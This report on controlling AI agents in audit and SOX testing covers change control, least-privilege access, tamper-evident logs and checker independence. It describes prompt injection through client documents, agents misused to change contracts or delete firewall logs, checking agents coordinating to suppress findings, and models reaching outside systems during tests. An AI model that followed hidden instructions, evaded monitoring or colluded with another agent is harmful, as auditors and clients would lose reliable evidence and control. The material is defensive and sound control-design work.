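Emett and colleagues suggest three metrics: the percentage of automatically approved transactions that stayed within the rules, the rates of overrides and escalations, and the number of conflicts of duties. The company should also keep the routing rulebook, simulation results, change approvals and user notifications. In their example, an internal audit system sends a control-testing project to a junior employee because someone tagged the employee's expertise incorrectly. The steward then adds a second check before the system routes any high-risk or SOX workpaper.

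These controls would help, but none of them tests whether the agent chose the right evidence. An agent that vouches receivables to the client's own cash report could score perfectly on all three metrics, as long as it sent the faulty workpaper to the right reviewer. An agent that does any testing therefore needs more than the controls on the orchestration list.

### How the minimum changes with the capability

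The expectations for extraction and for judgement fill some of that gap.

| | Data extraction | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Wrong or invented fields; poor reading of scans; lost record of the source | Invented content; outdated sources; too much trust in the output |
| Human review | Fields with low confidence scores; two reviewers before the company uses a new document template | A qualified reviewer for every material output |
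| Information to keep with the output | Source file, version and method of capture | Sources, model version and known limitations |
| Later checks | Compare extracted data with the source again | Compare forecasts with outcomes; hold independent challenge reviews |
| Suggested metrics | Accuracy by field and template; share of low-confidence records sent to review; completeness of source records | Forecast error; rate of invented content in a sample; share of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off |

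An extracted field has a correct answer on the page, so a company can measure accuracy and have people review only the doubtful fields. COSO expects a person to review every material judgement, because judgements often have no such answer, and it expects a record of reviewers' disagreements. The source record required for extraction would at least let a reviewer see that the receivables agent had used the cash report.

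Some of the metrics are weak evidence of quality. For instance, a company whose reviewers approved every decision without reading it would still have a sign-off on 100% of decisions. COSO also sets no target value for any metric. It lists the controls a company should have but does not specify how accurate the system must be, so it leaves as much to judgement on accuracy as the FRC does.

### Why a new prompt counts as a change to a control

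Most finance departments would recognise new code in the ledger system as a change to their controls. Editing an agent's instructions looks more like editing a document, but it can change the result of a test just as much. Emett and colleagues therefore want companies to manage prompts, models, thresholds and data connectors like other controlled system settings. The agent that tests the manufacturer's access review shows why:

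- **Prompt.** The old prompt tells the agent to report every account still open after its removal date. A new one asks for "significant delays", so the agent now decides which delays matter.
- **Model version.** A new model may interpret the same prompt differently, or ask for help less often.
- **Threshold.** A lower confidence threshold lets the agent clear more items without a person.
- **Data connector.** If the agent reads last night's copy of the user list instead of the live one, it misses accounts that IT opened today.

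A small change to a threshold can greatly increase errors. Suppose the receivables agent clears any match with a confidence score of at least 0.95. On 1,000 old items with known answers, it clears 900 and gets 4 of them wrong. Someone then lowers the threshold to 0.90 to save reviewers' time, and the agent clears 960 and gets 19 wrong. The error rate among cleared items has risen from 0.4% to 2%, and a quarter of the 60 additional items are wrong, although nobody has changed the model or the prompt.

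#### Approval

Emett and colleagues expect several people to approve a change to the threshold at which an agent posts transactions, and the company to log the evidence. The company then samples the results and keeps monitoring the model's behaviour for changes. The people who configure a system should not have authority to approve its outputs. COSO's earlier guidance on scripted bots, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024), describes a useful format for the change request, covering what will change, why, the expected effect and the risks.

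Changes from vendors need the same treatment, and COSO wants companies to reassess the risk before such a change affects their operations. To do that, they need either advance notice from the vendor or a contract that lets them stay on a fixed version. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) adds that an orchestrator may be free to choose a model for each task. The model could then change during a test without anyone's approval, unless the company restricts the agent to models it has already tested.

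#### Retesting

To retest an agent, the team runs the new version on a fixed set of test cases and compares the results with the old version's. The set should include some cases where the agent should stop and ask. Even if the agent makes no errors on 60 representative cases, its true error rate could still be nearly 5%, at a 95% confidence level. The team would need about 300 cases without an error to rule out a rate above 1%. It should also run some cases several times, because the same version may give different answers.

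A small edit to a prompt may not justify running all 300 cases. A sensible rule is to run a small subset after every change and the full set when the change could affect what the agent accepts as evidence or clears without review.

#### Rollback

Rollback means returning to the last approved version. In one of COSO's case examples, a legal team's contract tool becomes less accurate after a vendor updates its text recognition. Quarterly monitoring reveals the problem, and the team restores the old version within 24 hours. Because the checks are quarterly, the fault could have persisted for almost three months before the team found it.

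Restoring the old version does not correct the work done in the meantime. The team has to redo the affected workpapers, which are hard to find unless each one records the version that produced it. A company that rents its model also cannot restore a version the vendor has withdrawn, so it needs a manual procedure or a second tested model to fall back on.

#### Last year's tests

Change control also affects how much testing a company can carry over from one year to the next. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* lets an external auditor rely on an automated control without repeating the previous year's specific tests if the control has not changed and the general controls over the software are effective. Protiviti (2022), a consulting firm, describes three years as a generally accepted interval for full retesting, with an earlier retest after a significant configuration change.

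Agents fit this arrangement badly because their models and prompts may change several times a year. *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, an article from the Tennessee Society of CPAs (TSCPA), adds that generative AI's outputs are often not repeatable, so even an unchanged agent may not perform as it did in last year's test. A company that uses an agent in a control should expect to test it every year, and a SOX team should do the same with its testing agent.

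### Extending IT general controls to models and agents

COSO's 2026 publication extends IT general controls to models and the software around them, without repeating the established guidance on those controls. The accounting firm BDO's article *Artificial Intelligence* also keeps the four traditional areas of IT general controls and extends them to models, data pipelines, orchestration software and agents. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) gives example controls for each area.

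| Area | Controls for ordinary software | What a model or agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Approve permissions; remove leavers promptly | Include the agent's own permissions in the reviews |
| Program change | Test and approve changes; keep developers from releasing their own work | Apply this to prompts, models, thresholds and connectors; watch for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as data changes |
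| Operations | Monitor failed jobs and resolve errors | Set alerts for falling accuracy and unusual behaviour |
| Development | Test and approve a system before use; check migrated data | Keep training data separate from test data; test varied cases; document how the model reaches its results |

BDO wants auditors to check that access reviews cover agents, whether an agent is part of the ledger system, uses its screens as a person would, or connects directly through a programming interface. In the manufacturer's access review, a tester who only compares open accounts with the personnel department's list of leavers would miss a retired agent, because agents are never on that list.

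Companies often depend on vendors for some of these controls. The usual evidence that these controls work is a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor reports on the vendor's controls that affect its customers' financial reporting. KPMG warns that a standard SOC 1 report may not cover the risks of agents, and that vendors' AI certifications generally do not address the specific risks to financial reporting. The company still has to check which agent risks the SOC 1 report covers and test the controls for the rest itself.

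#### When management relies on an agent

How much evidence a company needs depends on what COSO calls AI reliance, which occurs when management uses an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control is well designed or works. Management then needs to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain clearly why it chose the sample, record how it resolved exceptions, and retain enough evidence to support its conclusion. BDO considers IT general controls far more important in these cases.

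By this definition, management relies on a testing agent whenever it accepts the agent's result without repeating the test. However, COSO's example of non-reliance is too broad, because it lets a person repeat the AI's matching for "all or a sample of items". Repeating five of 60 matches gives some evidence that the agent is accurate, but management still relies mainly on the agent for its conclusion about the other 55. BDO's wording is better because it asks whether someone has *sufficiently* repeated or independently validated the work.

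### What the guidance on scripted bots adds

The 2024 guidance on scripted bots contains 14 numbered requirements covering the decision to use a bot, access to it, changes to it, and its daily operation. Eulerich and colleagues ask companies to keep an inventory of bots that run unattended, test changes, prevent developers from releasing their own changes, log incidents, and prepare backups, and companies need to do all of this for agents too.

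The main difference is in monitoring. A bot follows fixed rules, so the 2024 monitoring requirement covers departures from the bot's schedule, such as a run that fails or takes too long. An agent can test the wrong document yet finish on time and report no errors, so the 2026 publication adds checks on output quality. It also accounts for changes that nobody at the company made, such as a vendor's update or a shift in the data.

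The older list is still the better checklist because its requirements are numbered and apply to every bot, whereas the 2026 controls are spread across the 17 principles and eight capability profiles. A company could apply the 14 requirements to all its agents and add controls for each capability. It could start by considering whether simpler software would do the job, a question that appears in both publications. For example, comparing a personnel list with a user list may need only a script.

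### The case for a fixed floor

COSO describes its lists as "minimum control expectations" but calls the contents of the capability profiles illustrative. KPMG says the publication does not update the 2013 framework or set required controls. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* likewise advises against treating it as a "prescriptive rulebook". A company or regulator that wants binding minimum controls would have to adopt them itself.

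If two divisions have to meet the same minimum controls, the audit committee can compare them. An outsider can also test a specific requirement, such as whether a second person approved a new prompt before its first use. A fixed requirement is also harder to skip under pressure. In January, with the accounts due, a manager can easily decide that a small prompt edit needs no retest. If the retest is mandatory, the manager has to record an exception and explain it to skip the test.

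The usual objection to a list of minimum controls is that people will complete it without controlling the risk. For example, a company could name a steward who approves every change within seconds and file simulation results that contain no difficult cases. COSO says that effective control takes judgement as well as adherence to procedures. A list can also omit the most important risk, as the orchestration profile does by leaving out the choice of evidence.

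Box-ticking is a real danger, which a company can reduce by testing whether the controls work. For example, it could submit a deliberately bad prompt in a test environment and see whether the approvers or the retest stop it. A company without minimum controls would still have to do this testing, with fewer defined requirements to test against.

A fixed minimum works best for controls that nearly every agent needs, such as a named owner, a version history, a second approver, a retest and a way to restore the previous version. The amount of human review and the acceptable error rate depend much more on the task, so companies should use judgement to set them. Small companies also need some flexibility, because a SOX team of two cannot assign different people to build, test, approve and release each change. The COSO framework allows alternative controls where full segregation of duties is impractical,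 so the finance director could approve the team's changes.

### What carries over to SOX teams and audit firms

Nearly all of COSO's approach carries over to management's SOX testing, because the company already uses the framework and this testing is part of its monitoring component. The main adjustment is to add controls over the evidence an agent chooses, since COSO wrote its orchestration profile mostly for routing. If the testing agent passes a control it should have failed, management has to repeat the test and evaluate whether its monitoring is deficient too.

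An audit firm can apply the capability types, change control and extended IT general controls to its own tools. The capability types would help it define which uses it certifies a tool for. The team that certifies the tools could also approve changes to prompts and models.

Other parts of the approach do not transfer to auditors. A company can decide, within the law, how much risk to accept in pursuit of its objectives, but an auditor has to gather enough evidence to meet auditing standards, even if the audit firm would accept more risk. The client's controls over its own AI do not cover the auditor's agent, and COSO's publication has no controls for keeping clients' records separate or protecting the auditor's independence.

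Timing updates is also harder for an audit firm, because one update can affect hundreds of engagements at different stages. If the model changes between a control test in August and the follow-up in February, the two results may differ even though the client's control hasn't changed. The firm can keep each engagement on one model version until the engagement ends. If it has to update sooner, it should rerun some of the August tests on the new version before comparing the results.

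## Treating the agent as a user: limits on access and actions

Companies have long controlled what employees can do in computer systems by giving each one a login, restricting it to what the job requires, and closing it when the employee leaves. Security specialists want firms to control agents in much the same way. They argue that nobody can list every mistake an agent might make, but a firm can decide in advance which files and systems the agent can reach. An agent with no means of sending email cannot email the manufacturer's customer list to the wrong person, even if its reasoning fails badly.

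The main principle is least privilege, which means giving a user or agent only the access its current task needs. KPMG applies it by treating agents as "privileged system actors" that people can halt and whose actions they can trace. The most detailed guide to such limits is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries.

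One of the agencies' scenarios shows how excess access causes harm. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to avoid delays, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker can then use the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs record these only as actions by a trusted agent.

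### OWASP's ten categories

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a list for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced its ten categories in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The examples below apply them to audits and SOX testing.

| Category | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Text in a client's PDF changes the agent's task | Treat documents as untrusted |
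| Tool misuse | An export tool copies the whole customer file | Narrow tools |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent runs under a partner's login | A separate identity |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A purchased PDF reader contains malicious code | Approved components and versions |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a script from a client's spreadsheet | An isolated machine |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false note from one job affects later ones | Separate memory for each engagement |
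| Insecure communication between agents | A forged message reports that matching is complete | Authenticated messages |
| Cascading failures | One agent's wrong exchange rate enters every later test | Checks between steps |
| Exploitation of human trust | A polished explanation persuades a reviewer to approve an error | Access to the underlying evidence |
| Rogue agents | The agent pursues something outside its task | Monitoring and shutdown |

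Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a named incident for six of the ten categories, but none of the incidents came from an audit. The list is therefore better evidence of how agents fail in general than of how often they fail in audit fieldwork. The categories also overlap. For example, tool misuse can result from excessive privileges or poisoned inputs, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

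### A login of its own

Giving an agent an employee's login is the quickest way to get it running, but the agent can then do everything that employee can do, which for a manager may include signing workpapers. The log records the agent's actions as the employee's, and the firm cannot switch off the agent's access without locking the employee out too. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a paper by the consulting firm Uniqus Consultech with contributions from Snowflake's head of internal audit, rules out shared human credentials for this kind of work. KPMG says that service accounts shared by several programs can also weaken the audit trail.

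The six agencies want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys. The firm keeps a register of agents and their approved roles, refuses access to any agent or key missing from it, and regularly compares it with the agents running. This comparison resembles the manufacturer's quarterly access review, but it covers agents instead of employees.

Access should also expire. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent gets permission at start-up and keeps relying on it. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's components can then use account functions that should have required a fresh check. An audit agent with the same fault might keep reading the manufacturer's bank files after the client withdrew permission. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job ends, and a check of identity and authorisation at every request.

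An agent with its own identity can still be misused. A "confused deputy" is a trusted agent that someone with less access tricks into doing what they could not do themselves. For instance, a trainee who cannot open the audit file of a client's competitor might get its contents by asking a firm-wide search agent that has access. The agent should return only what both it and the trainee are allowed to access.

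Uniqus Consultech warns that an agent's tools may let it do things that a user access review does not reveal. An agent with a read-only login to the ledger may also have a database connector that runs with administrator rights, so the reviewer has to examine both the login and the connector.

### Reading, drafting and signing

Agents need to read client records for most testing but rarely need to change them. An external auditor's agent should therefore have read-only access to the client's ledger. If the agent corrected a customer code there, it would alter the evidence, even if the correction was right. The change could also threaten the auditor's independence. CCAB's *Statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a consultation draft from the main UK and Irish accountancy bodies, warns that an agent making decisions for an audit client may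 put the auditor in management's role.

Management's SOX testing agent also needs read-only access. An agent that can post entries is another powerful account that the access review must cover, and its tests may no longer be independent of the process they examine.

A list of permitted tools and actions restricts access further. The agencies recommend approving specific versions of tools and verifying them regularly. Each tool also has to be limited in what it can do, because a single command-line tool, like the one in Huang and colleagues' test, can do almost anything the agent's account allows. A firm that permits such a tool has to set limits on the account and the machine instead, for example by blocking access to the network and to every folder outside the engagement.

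Preparing and approving should be separate permissions. The agent's account can edit draft workpapers but cannot sign them. Once a manager signs a workpaper, the audit software makes that version read-only, and any later change creates a new draft that needs another signature. Without this lock, an agent updating customer names across the file could alter a signed workpaper, leaving the manager's signature on changes the manager had not seen.

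The agencies describe a similar failure. A company gives an agent broad write access so it can install security updates, and a malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

### One engagement at a time

An agent can carry information between clients through saved notes, a shared search index or a temporary copy of a file. If a firm audits the manufacturer and its main competitor, a note about the manufacturer's discounts could reappear in the competitor's workpaper. Isolation by engagement prevents this because each engagement has its own storage, search, memory and credentials.

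Under the American Institute of CPAs' *Code of Professional Conduct* (2026), which binds its members, those serving competing clients should emphasise to staff and clients that disclosure is prohibited. A reminder is a reasonable control for people, but the firm has to block an agent working for one client from accessing the other client's records.

A firm that isolates its agents can still apply lessons from earlier work. Last year's audit of the same client is often useful, so the agent can have read-only access to it. The AICPA also lets members use expertise from earlier work if no client is identifiable or the client has consented. A firm could therefore use an improved lease-reading prompt on all its engagements, but it should first remove any example copied from a client's contract.

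### Instructions hidden in client documents

Prompt injection is possible because language models receive instructions and documents as one stream of text and have no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Auditors are unusually exposed because their documents come from the company being audited, where someone may want to mislead them. A supplier or customer could also plant instructions in an invoice or email that later becomes audit evidence.

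Firms can screen documents for suspicious text, but the agencies say input controls only "partially mitigate" many of the common risks. Firms therefore have to assume that some hidden instructions will get through. Uniqus Consultech requires that no such instruction be able to expand an agent's tools, permissions or routing.

One way to protect an agent from instructions hidden in documents is to separate the component that reads documents from the component that acts. The reading component extracts a payer, an amount and a date, and has no tools for sending or saving files. The matching component receives only those three fields, not the document. Software can reject a date field that contains anything except a date, so a hidden instruction is much less likely to reach a component that could carry it out.

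Even with this separation, hidden text could cause the reading component to return the wrong amount, and a contract summary needs free text that no simple rule can check. The access limits would contain the harm, but the tester would need independent evidence to find the error. The system should also report any hidden instruction to the audit team, because someone may have planted it to conceal fraud.

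### Limits in the system and limits in the prompt

A firm can make an agent less likely to send email by telling it not to in its prompt. To prevent email, the firm can give the agent no email tool and block its connection to outside addresses, provided these limits work.

| Purpose | Limit stated in the prompt | Limit enforced by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | "Do not edit the ledger" | Read-only account |
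| Separate clients | "Use only this client's files" | Credential for one engagement's storage |
| Prevent leaks | "Send nothing outside the firm" | No email tool; blocked network |
| Reserve approval for people | "Ask before signing" | No signing permission |

An agent can misread a stated limit, lose it while compressing its instructions, or follow text in a document that contradicts it. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during tests. The prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. A firm should therefore test each technical limit by attempting the forbidden action from the agent's own account, and repeat the test after any change to the configuration.

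Uniqus Consultech wants separation of duties enforced through identities, tools, data and configuration, "not merely stated in policy". Stated limits are still useful for rules whose violations software cannot easily detect. For example, an agent should not reveal to the client's finance staff which invoices the auditor suspects. The firm can put that rule in the prompt, but it should also require a person to approve the agent's messages before they are sent.

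### One request, from the bank file to the workpaper

In the receivables test, the agent requests the manufacturer's January bank statement, which the bank has sent directly to the audit firm. The request passes through a gateway, a program that decides whether to allow each of the agent's actions.

1. The gateway checks the agent's key against the register. An unregistered copy of the agent gets no further.
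2. It confirms that the employee who started the job belongs to the manufacturer's audit team.
3. It checks that the agent's credential covers this client and this year, and has not expired.
4. It checks the requested action. The list permits reading from the bank folder but not deleting from it.
5. A filter screens the statement for hidden instructions. The reading component then extracts the payer, amount and date.
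6. The matching component compares those fields with the invoice and writes the result to a draft workpaper.
7. The agent submits the draft for review, because its identity has no permission to sign.

If the filter misses some hidden text and the agent tries to send the customer list to an outside address, that attempt is a new request and goes back through the gateway. The gateway refuses it at step 4 because the agent's tool list has no email tool, and suspends the job because a bank-matching agent has no reason to send email.

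The same checks would not stop the agent from matching invoices to the client's own cash report if that report was also in the engagement's storage. The agent would have permission to read the report, but the match would be poor evidence.

### Stopping the agent

People need a procedure for stopping an agent without relying on it to stop itself. CCAB mentions "kill switches" as one possible safeguard. The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people by default, and that an agent's permissions be restricted automatically when it behaves unexpectedly.

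The most reliable way to stop an agent is to revoke its credentials and end its running processes. The firm has to do the same for any agents that the first one created, since these could otherwise continue the task. The team then preserves the record, identifies the files and systems the agent touched, and decides whether to restart the job or finish it by hand.

A job that stops halfway can also leave a misleading workpaper. If the agent has matched 30 of 60 invoices without finding an exception, it may look as if all 60 passed. The software should mark the workpaper incomplete and prevent anyone from signing it until a person has dealt with the other 30.

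### Sending client data to a vendor

When a vendor hosts the model, the agent sends the vendor whatever text the model needs to read. An external auditor is then disclosing client data to a third party. The AICPA's code gives its members two ways to do this:

- The member signs a confidentiality contract with the provider and obtains reasonable assurance that it has appropriate procedures to prevent unauthorised release.
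- The member obtains the client's specific consent before disclosing the information.

A firm that chooses the first option has to examine the vendor's procedures as well as the contract. The work this takes depends partly on how much information about those procedures is public.

CCAB's draft is stricter. It advises accountants never to put client data into an AI tool without specific consent, "particularly where" the tool may keep the data for training or expose it to the public. The word "particularly" shows that these risks are the main concern, but taken literally, the advice would require consent even if the vendor had excellent safeguards and a strong contract.

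An audit firm that works under both sets of rules could simply obtain consent in its engagement letter, where CCAB already wants firms to disclose their use of AI. According to *Accounting ethics in the age of AI*, a Journal of Accountancy article by a member of the AICPA's ethics staff, clients whose consent is required should understand what information the firm may use, why, and who may have access to it. Stating only that the firm "may use technology" would probably not tell them this.

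Confidentiality also applies after the firm shares data with a vendor. IESBA (2026), the international board whose ethics code underlies those of CCAB's members, lists confidentiality throughout the data lifecycle among the technology revisions that took effect in December 2024. The firm therefore needs to know how long the vendor keeps prompts and files before deleting them, whether backups contain them, and which employees and subcontractors can read them. IESBA planned no further changes to the code for now but intended to publish AI guidance in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it*.

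Management's SOX testers use their own company's data, so they do not need an audit client's consent. Because their files may contain payroll records and customers' bank details, the company still needs similar terms in its contract with the vendor.

### What a SOC 1 report may leave out

A vendor's SOC 1 report covers only the control objectives it lists, and those may not mention agents. KPMG notes that a vendor may include its agent controls in broader objectives for the whole accounting system. For example, an auditor might test whether employees have appropriate access to that system without testing which records its built-in agent can change.

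The vendor may also rent its model from another company. KPMG advises customers to consider whether such subcontractors are significant and, if so, to obtain their reports too. Otherwise a customer may have evidence about the accounting software but none about the company whose model processes the text.

A SOC 1 report may also depend on controls that the customer has to perform, called complementary user entity controls. KPMG expects these to matter more as vendors build AI into their products. If the vendor assumes that customers review the agent's output, and a customer assumes that the vendor has tested it, the output may not be adequately checked.

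A SOC 2 report can be more relevant to an audit firm choosing a tool, because it addresses security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The firm still has to check which of these subjects the report covers and whether it includes the agent. Uniqus Consultech advises treating vendor evidence as "input, not proof". To test its own configuration, which a vendor's report is unlikely to cover, a firm could set up two dummy engagements and try to retrieve the second client's files through the first client's agent.

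### Harm from permitted actions

Even perfect access controls can allow a harmful sequence of permitted actions. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a company with separate agents for sales, accounting, purchasing and personnel. Each agent passes its access review. But when a sale closes, the accounting agent records revenue before the related costs are fully visible, the purchasing agent buys outside services, and the personnel agent increases commissions. In 87 cases, the commission exceeds the profit left on the sale after those costs.

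Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, which advises companies on such controls. Their scenario does not show how often this happens, but it does show a weakness in reviewing one system at a time. An audit firm could have the same problem if one agent selected invoices, a second accepted the evidence and a third closed the exceptions. No single agent would have excessive access, but together they could complete the test without a person's judgement.

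Acciarri and Sullivan recommend evaluating duties across the whole chain and giving each transaction an identifier that every system records. For an audit firm, this means reviewing the agents' combined permissions and deciding where a person has to intervene.

### Does tight access remove the benefit?

An agent is useful partly because it can search for evidence and adapt when something has moved. If an employee must approve every folder and tool call, the agent may save little time. Teams under pressure may then grant it broad access, as the company in the procurement scenario did.

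The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. Taken literally, this advice excludes most audit fieldwork, because ledgers and bank statements are sensitive. A firm that gives agents client data therefore goes further than the agencies recommend, and should record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

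Limiting an agent's actions usually interferes with its work less than limiting what it can read. To match invoices, an agent must read many files, but it rarely needs to change the ledger, sign a workpaper or write to a stranger. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested worked inside one folder per client, so an agent confined to one engagement can still search for evidence. A sensible compromise is to let the agent read most of the engagement's files but take very few actions. The firm can still withhold payroll or other especially sensitive records unless the test requires them.

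Limiting each agent to one client's records will sacrifice some benefits. An agent that could search every client's records might notice the same false supplier at several companies, which isolated agents would miss. But that search would use each client's confidential records for purposes beyond its own audit, and warning one client could disclose information about another. A firm that wants this benefit needs a separate arrangement with its clients' consent.

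The agencies recommend widening access in stages and reducing it after failures. A firm could begin by giving the agent read-only access and having it draft workpapers, then let it send standard requests to named client contacts. The gateway's refusals would help the firm decide when to widen access. Repeated refusals of legitimate requests suggest that the limits are too tight. An attempt to open another client's folder is a reason to investigate before granting more access.

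## Keeping the checking agent independent of the work it checks

Tight permissions do not make an agent's matches correct, so firms may want a second agent to check the first. The FRC's safeguards include a second model that reviews the first one's output. This helps only if the second model catches errors the first one missed. Suppose the manufacturer buys its invoice-matching agent and its SOX testing agent from the same vendor. If both run on the same model and read files through the same connector, the testing agent may well make the same mistakes as the matching agent.

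### When two checks amount to one

Suppose two agents each miss 20% of the faults in a set of invoices. If their misses are independent, the second agent misses a fifth of what the first one missed, so 4% of the faults get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 20% get past both, the same as with one agent.

Most pairs probably fall in between. If each agent misses a share *p* of faults and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both miss a given fault is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 20% and a correlation of 0.5, that chance is 12%.

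*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026), which borrows from reliability engineering, gives the general form of this formula for agents with different miss rates. If the agents are independent, the formula reduces to the product of their two miss rates, which is the chance that both miss the fault. The paper later mistakenly gives the same product as the chance that an outside auditor catches a fault, which would mean that two fairly good checkers together catch only 4% of faults.

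Adding more agents of the same kind may not help much. Suppose every agent built on a certain model misses the same 10% of faults, and each independently misses a ninth of the rest, so that each misses 20% overall. Two such agents would both miss about 11% of faults. A third would bring the figure close to 10%, and adding more could never bring it below 10%. Pairing one agent with an independent checker that also misses 20% would bring it to 4%. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that data on pairs of agents cannot show whether such a floor exists, because the same figures could arise if faults vary in difficulty.

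*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, so better models will not necessarily provide more independent second opinions.

Buying the second model from another company only partly solves the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different developers, on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, since three people who each give a coin toss a 50% chance of landing heads will all be wrong by the same amount without sharing any flaw. In a small test on difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all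 four models got the same 6 of 46 questions wrong. These tests did not use audit evidence, and several of the models are now old, so the results are better evidence that models from different companies share errors than of any particular correlation.

### Grading independence on three scales

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade independence from 0 to 3 on three scales, and they use the same scales whether an agent is being audited or doing the audit. Auditors, by contrast, usually treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money.

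| Grade | Who controls the checker | What the two systems share | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Model, version, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the model provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before the record is sealed |
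| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No learned component; the checker also gets its data separately | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator therefore gets grade 0 if it runs the audited company's own model on that company's self-reported logs. If a vendor will not disclose which model it uses, the grade on the second scale can be no higher than 1. A named person, not an AI system, issues the opinion.

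The lowest-grade rule prevents a strong result on one scale from hiding a serious weakness on another, but it discards information. In the paper's calculations, some grade 1 arrangements detect nothing in the worst case, while one detects more than a grade 2 arrangement. A firm should therefore report all three grades. The paper's suggested minimum for high-risk uses, grade 2 on every scale, is a placeholder that nobody has calibrated.

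### Four faults in a procurement audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander's example is an agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and goods receipts, then reports any exceptions. They consider three ways to audit it:

- **Self-attestation (0, 0, 0).** The agent reports on its own exceptions each month.
- **Internal audit on the same model family (1, 0, 1).** A second agent repeats the matching, using the same connectors and the provider's logs.
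- **Outside audit on separate systems (2, 3, 3).** An outside firm repeats the matching with another vendor's model and a program that follows fixed rules. The agent's records are signed, and an outside party holds a means of detecting changes.

| Fault | Self-attestation | Internal audit, same model family | Outside audit, separate systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden note suppresses an exception | Not at all | By chance, with correlated misses | By chance, with nearly independent misses |
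| Duplicate invoice with altered payee details | By chance | By chance, with correlated misses | With certainty |
| Operator alters the exception log | Not at all | Not at all | With certainty |
| The two agents coordinate to suppress a finding | No second agent | Not at all | Design removes the shared channel; any other by chance |

If a supplier hides a note that makes the first agent suppress an exception, the same note would tend to work on a second agent from the same model family. Another vendor's model may resist it, but nobody can guarantee that. A fixed-rule program would probably do better on simple exceptions, such as an invoice that exceeds its purchase order, because it compares the amounts and never interprets the note.

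A program's "certainty" is limited to the cases its rules cover. A program that checks for repeated invoice numbers and amounts will find a duplicate even if the payee's bank details have changed. It will miss a duplicate whose invoice number has also changed, unless someone wrote a rule for that case.

Replacing the model does not help if the log has been altered. If an operator deletes an exception and the checker sees only the edited log, the checker cannot find the exception, however good it is. Coordination between the two agents needs a different remedy, which is to remove the components and channels they share. A firm still cannot rule out every other route, so the paper treats detection of any remaining coordination as a matter of chance.

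Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate detection rates for faults that the first agent missed. The internal audit finds and reports 5.9% of the first two kinds and none of the others. The outside audit finds and reports at least 77.3% of every kind. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs rather than measuring them, and the 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible inputs. The calculation also leaves out testing that the internal auditors do themselves. A tester who compares ten invoices with their orders by hand shares no software with the agent, so a real internal audit team could do much better.

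### Making changes to a log visible

A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect changes, though it does not prevent them. It relies on hashes, short codes that software calculates from data. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, links log entries with hashes. If someone altered entry 41 in the manufacturer's log, which records that an invoice exceeded its purchase order, the entry would no longer match its original hash.

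1. The software calculates a hash for entry 41 from its number, its content and the hash of entry 40.
2. Entry 42 includes the hash of entry 41 in its own calculation. Every later hash therefore depends on entry 41.
3. The software regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside the operator's control, such as the external auditor.
4. An operator changes entry 41 to "matched". When a checker recalculates the hashes from the first entry, the result for entry 41 no longer agrees with the stored hash.
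5. A more careful operator also recalculates entry 41's hash and all the later ones. The log is now consistent, but it no longer agrees with the hash that the auditor holds.

Without the outside copy, the careful operator would succeed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that if a company keeps such a log entirely within its own systems, the log's readers still have to trust the operator. Even with outside copies, an operator can rewrite entries made since the last copy, so hourly copies are safer than monthly ones.

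A firm can still delete old client data. In the aiAuthZ design, the chain covers a hash of each entry's content, so the software can erase the content without breaking the chain.

More seriously, the chain cannot reveal an entry the agent never wrote. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. A firm should therefore, at a minimum, log the agent's requests at the gateway that authorises them.

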